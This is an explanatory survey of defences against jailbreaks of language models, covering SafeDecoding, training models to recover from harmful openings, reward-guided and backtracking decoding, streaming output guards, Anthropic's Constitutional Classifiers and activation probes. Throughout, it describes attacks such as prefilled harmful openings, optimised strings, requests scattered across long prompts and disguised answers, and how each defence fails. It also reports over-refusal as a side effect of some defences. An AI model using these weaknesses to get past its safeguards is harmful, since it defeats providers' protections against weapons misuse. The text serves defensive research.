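The user's message may also be only a small part of what the model processes. A user may make a harmless request to summarise a web page, but the page that the agent loads may contain instructions from someone else. Lenin and colleagues point out that documents and the output of software tools can also contain such instructions. A filter that checks only the user's message misses them. To catch them, the provider has to screen each new piece of text before the model uses it, which may mean hundreds of checks in a single agent task.

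An attacker can also spread a request over separate parts of a long prompt and leave the model to combine them. Checking the prompt in chunks can fail because each chunk may be harmless on its own. Checking the whole prompt keeps the parts together, but the surrounding text can dilute them, and the guard must be able to work out what they mean together. Researchers have proved limits on what a filter much weaker than the guarded model can detect.

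Sometimes the prompt contains no harmful request. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an innocent question about how toxic a pesticide is, which the model answers with several harmless paragraphs and then a method for making the chemical. An exchange classifier, which also sees the answer, could catch this, but an input filter would have to block the question, even for farmers and doctors who have good reason to ask it.

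## Changing which words the model picks

After a prompt gets past the input filter, the system picks each token of the answer using probabilities the model computes. A provider can change how the system picks. This can work as a defence because a successful jailbreak rarely makes a refusal impossible. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, looked at the first token of answers to jailbreak prompts. In one example, "Sure" was by far the most probable, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, still ranked near the top.

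### SafeDecoding step by step

SafeDecoding needs a second version of the model that refuses more readily. To make it, Xu and colleagues gave the original model 36 harmful requests, collected up to two answers to each, and kept those that GPT-4 recognised as refusals. They then fine-tuned a copy on these refusals, which took less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals because a copy trained on other text might prefer different opening words, leaving the two versions with few sensible candidate words in common.

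Given a user's prompt, both versions rank the possible next tokens. The system takes the top k tokens from each list and keeps those in both, raising k until the lists share at least five. The original model's list favours fluent, useful answers, and the copy's favours safe ones.

The system then gives each shared token a new value:

P_new = P_original + α · (P_copy − P_original)

The provider sets the strength α. At 0 the result is the original model's probability, and at 1 it is the copy's. Xu and colleagues used 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two. Finally, the system rescales the values so they add up to 100%.

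Suppose a jailbreak leaves three candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Original model | Safety-tuned copy | Combined, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| Here | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Sorry | 15% | 35% | 75% |

For "Sorry", the calculation is 0.15 + 3 × (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.75. On its own, the copy would still be more likely to open with "Sure". For a harmless request, the two versions usually give similar probabilities, so the formula changes little.

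SafeDecoding applies this method only to the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest alone. Applying it to the whole answer would make the model overcautious and require both versions to compute every token. In tests on Vicuna, an open chat model, applying it to more than two tokens made little further difference.

The table shows attack success rates without and with the defence. All five models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the figures are out of date.

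| Model | Optimised strings | Prompts reworded by another model | Nested stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 32% → 0% | 18% → 4% | 10% → 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% → 4% | 88% → 4% | 100% → 0% |
| Guanaco | 98% → 18% | 72% → 6% | 100% → 2% |
| Falcon | 90% → 8% | 72% → 12% | 96% → 0% |
| Dolphin | 96% → 24% | 82% → 64% | 100% → 100% |

The defence may have worked so much less well on Dolphin because Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, and SafeDecoding can only amplify refusals that are already fairly likely.

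The success rates probably make the defence look better than it is. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained a stock refusal phrase, but they report that 31 of 250 responses refused at first and then complied. On Guanaco, the nested stories succeeded only 2% of the time by this count, yet GPT-4 gave the answers an average harm rating of 2.54, on a scale where 1 is harmless and 5 is extremely harmful.

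Quality dropped slightly. On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Vicuna's safety-tuned copy scored 3.46 when it answered alone, because it refused many harmless requests.

SafeDecoding raised the average time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. The copy helps choose only two tokens, so a longer answer adds almost nothing to its work. A longer prompt adds more, because the copy has to process the whole prompt before it can rank any tokens. On a million-token prompt with a short answer, SafeDecoding would nearly double the computation. The copy is as large as the model it protects, so the extra work also grows with the size of the model.

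### Why the opening matters so much

The defence can stop after two tokens because refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions and showed that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They also found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

If h is a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

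P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the left side close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor may still be close to 1, so the model will complete the harmful answer if anything gets it past the first token.

To measure this, Qi and colleagues started each answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases after 5 such tokens and in 57.0% after 40. An attacker can also avoid the opening refusal by chance, by sampling many answers with different temperatures and other decoding settings. This succeeded for 54.9% of the requests.

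A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that the first few tokens of a response matter for safety. Training the model on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

Training on complete refusals has little effect beyond the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this is because the later words of a refusal are easy to predict once it has begun, so the model learns little from them. The paper also shows that an attack can work by disturbing the middle of an answer, which a defence of the opening would miss.

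SafeDecoding has this weakness too. When *SafeThinker* (2026) retested it on Llama 3 with the first 20 tokens of the answer set in advance, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. A provider can prevent this attack by not letting users write the start of the model's answer, but other jailbreaks can still get the model to start its answer by complying.

### Training the model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Each "safety recovery example" consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The text is deliberately incoherent, since it breaks off in mid-sentence to refuse. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The training minimises

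0.2 · E[−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term rewards the model for refusing after a harmful opening. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting, since x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer to it.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such triplets together with the harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates on the same set of harmful requests.

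| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised strings | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy adds no computation when the model is in use. It worked best against the kind of attack that the training imitated, and much less well against optimised strings. The tests stopped at 40 fixed tokens, so they do not show whether the model would recover after several paragraphs.

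Later training methods have had mixed results. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the average attack success rate with 5 to 25 fixed tokens from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls safety training that reaches deep into an answer an open challenge.

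Retraining a large model is expensive, so in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) gave recovery training only to a small model and used it to steer a larger one. They combined this with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. The small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than writing them one at a time.

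Simply replacing SafeDecoding's copy with a small model did not work. When TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) steered Llama 2 13B, a high α badly damaged the larger model's mathematics and a low α gave too little protection. Wang, Zhu and Cheng therefore made the method depend on how often the system accepts the small model's drafts. Frequent acceptance suggests a harmless request, so the system uses the tokens that both models rank highly, or the large model's list if its top tokens are missing from the shared set. Frequent rejection suggests a jailbreak, so the system considers the top tokens from either list, including refusals that the large model ranks low. Generation was faster than with the large model alone, and only the small model received extra safety training.

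Speculative decoding can also weaken a model's safety. Some versions save time by accepting drafts that differ slightly from what the large model would have written. According to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), these differences hardly affect general test scores but can affect safety much more. Its remedy is to check early draft tokens more strictly than later ones.

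### Scoring candidates with a reward model

Reward-guided decoding can steer every token of an answer. It uses a reward model, which scores text according to people's preferences, for instance for being helpful and harmless. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the language model's k most probable tokens and score each one by

s(v) = LM(v | text so far) + w · r(text so far, v)

Here LM is the score that the language model gives token v, r is the reward for the text with v added, and w is the weight of the reward. The system picks the token with the highest total, adds it to the text, and repeats.

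With k = 10, the average reward of LLaMA-7B's answers rose by 19.56%, so the method did what it was designed to do. However, the same reward model both chose the tokens and graded the answers, and the experiments used ordinary conversations, not jailbreaks. Setting the weight too high made the answers less coherent.

For each token, the system runs the language model once and the reward model k times:

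T = T_LM + k · T_reward

If the reward model is one eighth the size of the language model and k is 10, generation takes roughly 2.25 times the usual computation (1 + 10/8). With the same reward model and a language model ten times larger, it would take about 1.1 times. This reduction disappears if the larger model needs a larger reward model to score its answers.

This extra work continues until the answer ends, unlike SafeDecoding's. Each new token also takes longer to process as the text grows, because the model compares it with all the earlier ones. Khanov and colleagues calculate that the total work for a text of m tokens, including the prompt, grows in proportion to k·m², compared with m² for ordinary decoding. In practice, generation with OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, took 1.9 times as long.

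Calls to the reward model can take more computation than their benefit justifies. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B with Llama Guard 3 1B as the reward model, and forced each answer to begin with a harmful 10-token opening. They used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the best ones. Considering four continuations of each partial answer instead of two reduced attack success from 78% to 56%, but raised computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Writing several complete answers and keeping the one with the best score was more effective for the same computation.

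Qiu and colleagues then trained a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call. When each method had the same amount of computation, the success rates were:

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% |
| Beam search | 75.8% |
| Best of several complete answers | 58.2% |
| Beam search with the one-call reward model | 40.9% |

A wider search reduced the rate to 33.6%, which is still high. The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, so the tests provide little evidence about harm that would appear later in a longer answer.

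The one-call model cannot reliably score tokens that were missing from its training data, many of them non-English, so the system bans them. That could make the defence unsuitable for users who write in languages other than English. However, its refusals were sometimes more useful than a stock phrase. In one example, the defended model broke off a harmful answer about suicide and suggested a crisis hotline.

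A system can also score blocks of text instead of single tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a method that writes K versions of the next M tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues from there. This takes about as much computation as writing K full answers, but the system can show text to the user after each block instead of waiting for all K answers to finish.

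### Generating, checking and rewinding

Even a carefully chosen token can lead to a harmful sentence. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) explores possible continuations before choosing one, using the language model itself to evaluate them. It needs neither training nor a second model.

The system generates several candidate continuations, each a few tokens long. It extends one of them and asks the model whether the result is harmful, which gives a score between −1 (harmful) and +1 (harmless). It then rewinds to the starting point and explores again, favouring the candidate with the highest value of

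v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

The first term, v, is the average score of the continuations explored from that candidate. The second term encourages the system to try alternatives. In it, p is the probability the model gives the candidate, n is how often the system has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c sets how much exploration counts. Once a candidate has scored well enough or the limit on tries is reached, the system adds the most-tried candidate to the answer and starts on the next few tokens.

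On Vicuna models from 2023, RAIN protected larger models better. These are the success rates of optimised strings:

| Strings used (success without → with RAIN) | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made separately for each model | 86% → 72% | 83% → 38% | 94% → 19% |
| One string made on the 7B and 13B models together | 80% → 55% | 79% → 32% | 34% → 10% |

A likely reason is that larger models are better at evaluating their own text. LLaMA 7B classified answers correctly 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, compared with 81% for LLaMA 30B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. However, the attackers did not adapt their strings to RAIN, and Li and colleagues make no claim about attackers who do.

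RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers to sensitive questions from 82% to 97% without making its answers less helpful, though it made smaller models slightly less helpful. Choosing the best of 500 complete answers raised LLaMA 30B's share only to 88%.

RAIN is slow because the full-size model does all the exploring and judging. The model has to generate and evaluate text on each try, and the search repeats for every few tokens of the answer. With RAIN, generation took 4.4 times as long for LLaMA 30B and 3.8 times as long for LLaMA-2 70B. The relative slowdown was smaller for LLaMA-2 70B because it is the safer model and its searches ended sooner, but total computation still grows with model size. These times were measured on ordinary sensitive questions, and a jailbreak that makes most continuations harmful would probably require longer searches.

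A model can also learn to rewind without a search. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to produce a special marker when its partial answer is unsafe. The model then writes a new answer from the beginning, and the system deletes the old one before returning the result. This adds little overhead unless the model restarts, but in a long document one bad sentence would make the model discard pages of good text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model return to any earlier point, and *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has it output the number of tokens to delete, so it doesn't have to copy out the faulty passage. But if the system shows text as the model writes it, the user may read the unsafe part before it disappears.

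### Reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, its first two tokens usually begin the chain of thought. SafeDecoding would act on those tokens, perhaps thousands of tokens before the visible answer. But *ReasoningGuard* reports that harmful content is especially likely in the middle and later steps of the reasoning.

A model may lose its tendency to refuse before it answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal in the activations of several reasoning models. The signal was present early in the reasoning but dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker ends the chain of thought.

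Newer defences therefore act during the reasoning. ReasoningGuard uses the model's attention to find important points in the chain of thought, inserts a reflection on safety there, and samples several continuations. *SFCoT* (2026) scores each step for wording, meaning and compliance with policy, and corrects steps that look unsafe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead changes the training so that the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. This safety training had its strongest effect around the decision rather than in the first few tokens.

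Even late in an answer, a model's activations may still indicate whether the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into partly written answers. Activations at this marker separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at ordinary tokens, and the separation improved as the answer grew longer. A system could use this signal to decide when to intervene.

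Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, combine checking and rewinding with speculative decoding. A small model drafts a reasoning step, and the large model rates its quality while a probe on the large model rates its safety in the same pass. If the step looks unsafe, the system deletes it, inserts a reminder to check for harm, and has the small model draft K alternatives. It continues with the one the probe rates safest. If each draft has a probability p of being safe, the chance of at least one safe draft is

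1 − (1 − p)^K

With eight drafts, this comes to 83% if p is 20%, but 8% if p is 1%. Going back a step and adding the reminder should both raise p, so the system should need fewer drafts. In the formula, a step counts as safe if the probe rates it safe, but a jailbreak that also misleads the probe would get through.

With Qwen3-32B as the large model and Qwen3-1.7B as the small one, SafeSpec reduced attack success rates by 15% and still generated harmless answers 2.06 times as fast as the large model without speculative decoding. This is a much better speed result than RAIN's, mainly because the small model does the drafting and the probe adds almost no computation. Rewinding also suits hidden reasoning, since the system can delete an unsafe step before the user sees anything.

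Such gains may not be typical. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the inference-time defences it examined for reasoning models either had little effect on attack success or reduced it by making the models refuse harmless requests more often.

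## Checking the output as it is written

Decoding defences steer the model towards a safe answer, whereas an output classifier doesn't affect the wording and only stops the answer if it becomes harmful. The classifier can catch a jailbreak that got past both the input filter and refusal training, even a new one, as long as the harmful text is recognisable.

Many output classifiers judge only complete answers. A provider could run one on unfinished answers, but Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference* that this lowers its accuracy because it was trained only on complete ones. They built a training set of 29,000 prompts and answers with more detailed labels, so that a classifier could learn from individual tokens.

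A streaming classifier scores text as it appears. After each token t, it computes pₜ, the probability that the answer is harmful given the text so far. The system stops the answer as soon as a score reaches a threshold τ, so it blocks an answer of n tokens if

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ τ

A single high score is enough to flag an answer, so the chance of a false positive grows with the answer's length, as it does when a guard checks a long prompt in chunks. A streaming classifier therefore needs some way to ignore isolated high scores.

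A system can also score text in batches instead of after every token. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for complete sentences, because scoring fragments leads to unstable verdicts and frequent false positives. It shows the user only sentences that have passed. A larger batch gives the classifier more context, but the model writes more text between checks.

An ordinary guard model would have to reread everything written so far at each check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulates this with a check every 32 tokens. At that rate, a 1,024-token answer needs 32 checks, which cover 16,896 tokens in total, over 16 times its length. A streaming guard keeps its intermediate results and processes each token once. In the report's simulation, its running time grew nearly in proportion to the length of the answer.

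### Stopping too early or too late

The opening of an answer is often ambiguous. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, an answer starts to describe what someone would need to make a certain compound, and could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping the answer at once may deny a student a legitimate explanation, but waiting for more evidence may give an attacker the first steps.

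HaloGuard 2.0, which Lenin and colleagues released in November 2026, is an open streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters. It reads the prompt and the answer and computes a probability of harm for each token of the answer. It stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches a harmful answer of only a few words, and the lower one catches an answer that drifts into harm gradually.

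An early version of the guard mostly judged the prompt. In 98% of its harmful training examples, the answer was harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training without learning where harm begins. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but only one turned harmful, partway through. The guard stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it did stop a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

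To correct this, they fine-tuned a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers, made up of safe and harmful responses to the same prompts. About half of the harmful ones began safely. They then averaged the weights of the original and the copy. On six public test sets, the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The false positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and the share of harmful answers missed fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. These scores probably overstate the guard's performance, because Lenin and colleagues based some of the new training data on its mistakes in the same six test sets.

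Averaging the weights also made the guard worse at catching harm that starts partway through an answer. In an earlier round of the work, the corrected copy alone caught 72.6% of such answers, while the average of the two models caught 47.6%. Yet the average had the higher F1 score, at 81.0 compared with 76.3. A provider that chooses a streaming guard by its benchmark score may therefore get one that is worse at its main task.

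Other guards can also stop too early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first harmful token in 300 answers, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard tended to stop well before it. Qwen3Guard's developers report that in 86% of 813 answers, the first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. These results are partly compatible, since a flag can fall in the right sentence but before the harmful words. The two studies also used different answers, and *NExT-Guard* presents a rival guard.

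Detection takes longer when the text includes a chain of thought, which tends to be informal and loosely organised. In a test on 569 such texts, Qwen3Guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

Users may see part of a harmful answer before the guard stops it. To limit this, Lenin and colleagues suggest that for the most dangerous subjects, providers hold back a short stretch of text until the guard has checked what follows. Qwen3Guard's developers tried this with a 40-token buffer. When the guard flagged something, the system deleted the passage and let the model try again, up to five times. According to one judge, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned first.

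The guard's speed matters less, because it can score one token while the model generates the next. On one graphics processor, HaloGuard 2.0 takes about 24 milliseconds to process one token from each of 64 answers at once, so it would slow down only a model that writes more than about 42 tokens a second per answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Guards such as HaloGuard 2.0 cover many kinds of harm but still miss a substantial share of it. Anthropic built a narrower defence against universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this defence, which combines an input filter with a streaming output classifier.

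Anthropic trains both classifiers on synthetic data. It first writes a "constitution", here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes prompts and answers for every item on the list. Other models translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The training data also includes harmless requests that contractors wrote. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

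The output classifier learns to predict from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. In use, the highest score so far decides whether the answer continues, so the training should reflect that maximum. But training on the maximum alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore move gradually from one to the other:

p = (1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · max(p₁, …, pₜ)

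The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions about weapons. A language model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. About 183 people took part actively. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the total is usually described as "over 3,000 hours".

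None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Many of the more successful reports relied on weaknesses in the grading, for example very long answers that earned points but were of little use.

Partial success matters less if an attacker needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker could fill some gaps from other sources.

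The prototype was far too strict for public use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then trained a version that covered chemical weapons and needed less computing, using more examples of permitted content. Compared with having no filter, this version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and was not statistically significant. The prototype, not this later version, withstood the 3,000 hours of testing, although people often quote the two sets of results together.

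Sharma and colleagues tested the version that needs less compute on jailbreaks they generated automatically. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a separate analysis of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded 14% of the time with refusal training alone, 2% with the prototype's input filter added, and 0.5% with its output classifier as well. Larger classifiers also caught more jailbreaks than smaller ones at the same false positive rate.

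In February 2025, Anthropic opened a classifier-protected version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

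The tests also showed that users can still see more of an answer after the output classifier has correctly flagged it. One report in the earlier bounty programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let the system show up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that Anthropic's further testing found in this design, and a redesign that addresses them. The input filter could miss a harmful request scattered through a longer text. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier sometimes failed to recognise as harmful because it did not have the prompt.

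Such attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%, so an attacker using the second attack would get little reliable scientific help. The large difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks might weaken the model even less.

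The redesign started with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. If the answer calls a dangerous chemical by a harmless name, the classifier can use the prompt to tell what the name means. If the prompt scatters a request in parts for the model to assemble, the classifier may recognise the request once the answer begins. Anthropic's existing input filter also worked well as an exchange classifier, so Anthropic did not need a new training method.

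Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk failures, which they define as attacks that answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the system with separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a failure rate less than half as high. Four attacks on the older design answered all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to develop. One attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and took 100 hours.

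The comparison is uncertain because there were so few failures. If the two systems were equally strong and every query were an independent attempt, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

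The exchange classifier increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%. The older design used a small model to check the answers, while the exchange classifier uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model, to check both the prompt and the answer.

### The cost of a cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a large classifier does not need to check all of them. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The first classifier can have a fairly high false positive rate, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

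If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per conversation, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share f of the traffic goes on to it, then the average cost per conversation is

c₁ + f · c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. Setting the second classifier's compute to c₂ = 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Halving the share passed on would reduce the total only to 0.383, but a first stage that used almost no compute would reduce it to about 0.1.

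By this calculation, the cascade should use less than half as much compute as running the second-stage classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report that it used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from the new second-stage classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with a more efficient setup. By itself, that classifier used a third as much compute as the original.

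An attack can defeat a cascade by getting past either classifier, so Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Testers found 5 high-risk failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and needed an average of 33 hours for each. No attack in the bounty programme produced answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty programme can miss attacks that a more skilled or better equipped group would find.

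OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology instead of signs of a jailbreak. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for models that process images as well as text. A small guard scores every token, and a larger reasoning model reviews only what the small one flags.

### Probes

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses the activations that the guarded model has already computed. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each activation by a trained weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

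zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of the model's activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A positive z means a probability above 50%. The best version combines activations from all the model's layers.

A probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

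A single token can produce a high score by accident. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the scores over the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

An M of about 16 worked best. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. Without averaging, the high score alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm. The average is about −1.4, which gives only 20%. But averaging also delays detection. If the scores change from −2 to +2 when harmful text begins, the probability reaches 50% only after eight harmful tokens. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

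The training data says whether a whole exchange is harmful, but not where the harm begins. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a probability of about 50%. Anthropic instead gives each token a weight that depends on its score:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / T) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / T)

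The temperature T, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores now have little effect, so the probe can treat the paragraph as harmless without a large penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange receives a large weight and so a large penalty. This suits a streaming system, in which one false alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the separate Haiku 4.5 classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

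### The combined system

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic ran this system alongside live traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the earlier formula gives a compute figure of about 0.055, an eighth of the cascade's 0.433, which agrees with the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier.

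The table compares the four designs. Costs are relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

| Design | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
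| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version. Part of the difference arises because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing.

The size of the reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the table, the older design refused 0.073% of the traffic, which makes the drop about a third. In the same table, the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system. The 0.05% covers all flagged queries, so it may include some real attacks.

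Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk failure, after 30 hours of work. The failure did not yield answers to all eight questions. The failure rate is the lowest of the four, but one failure is too few to estimate the true rate well. Between the tests, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and started showing testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes could have affected how many failures testers found.

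All these figures come from Anthropic's own programme. The UK and US governments' AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report their results separately. The tests cover only weapons-related subjects, where Anthropic can describe the forbidden material fairly precisely, so they do not show how well the design would work for fraud or hacking. They also predate the classifiers in Claude Fable 5.

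### Probes on long text

Cunningham and colleagues limited the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token window, when they analysed the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing types of probe trained on short prompts did not work reliably on long ones. They studied prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks and did not test probes on the model's answers.

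A probe that averages over the whole text has the same weakness as a plain perplexity filter, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average of a long prompt.

One solution is to use the highest score instead, because harmless text around the passage does not lower it. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across all tokens, and adds these together. Another of their designs averages over every ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, which reduces the effect of isolated spikes.

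Training directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. The new designs solved much of the length problem, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations over several turns.

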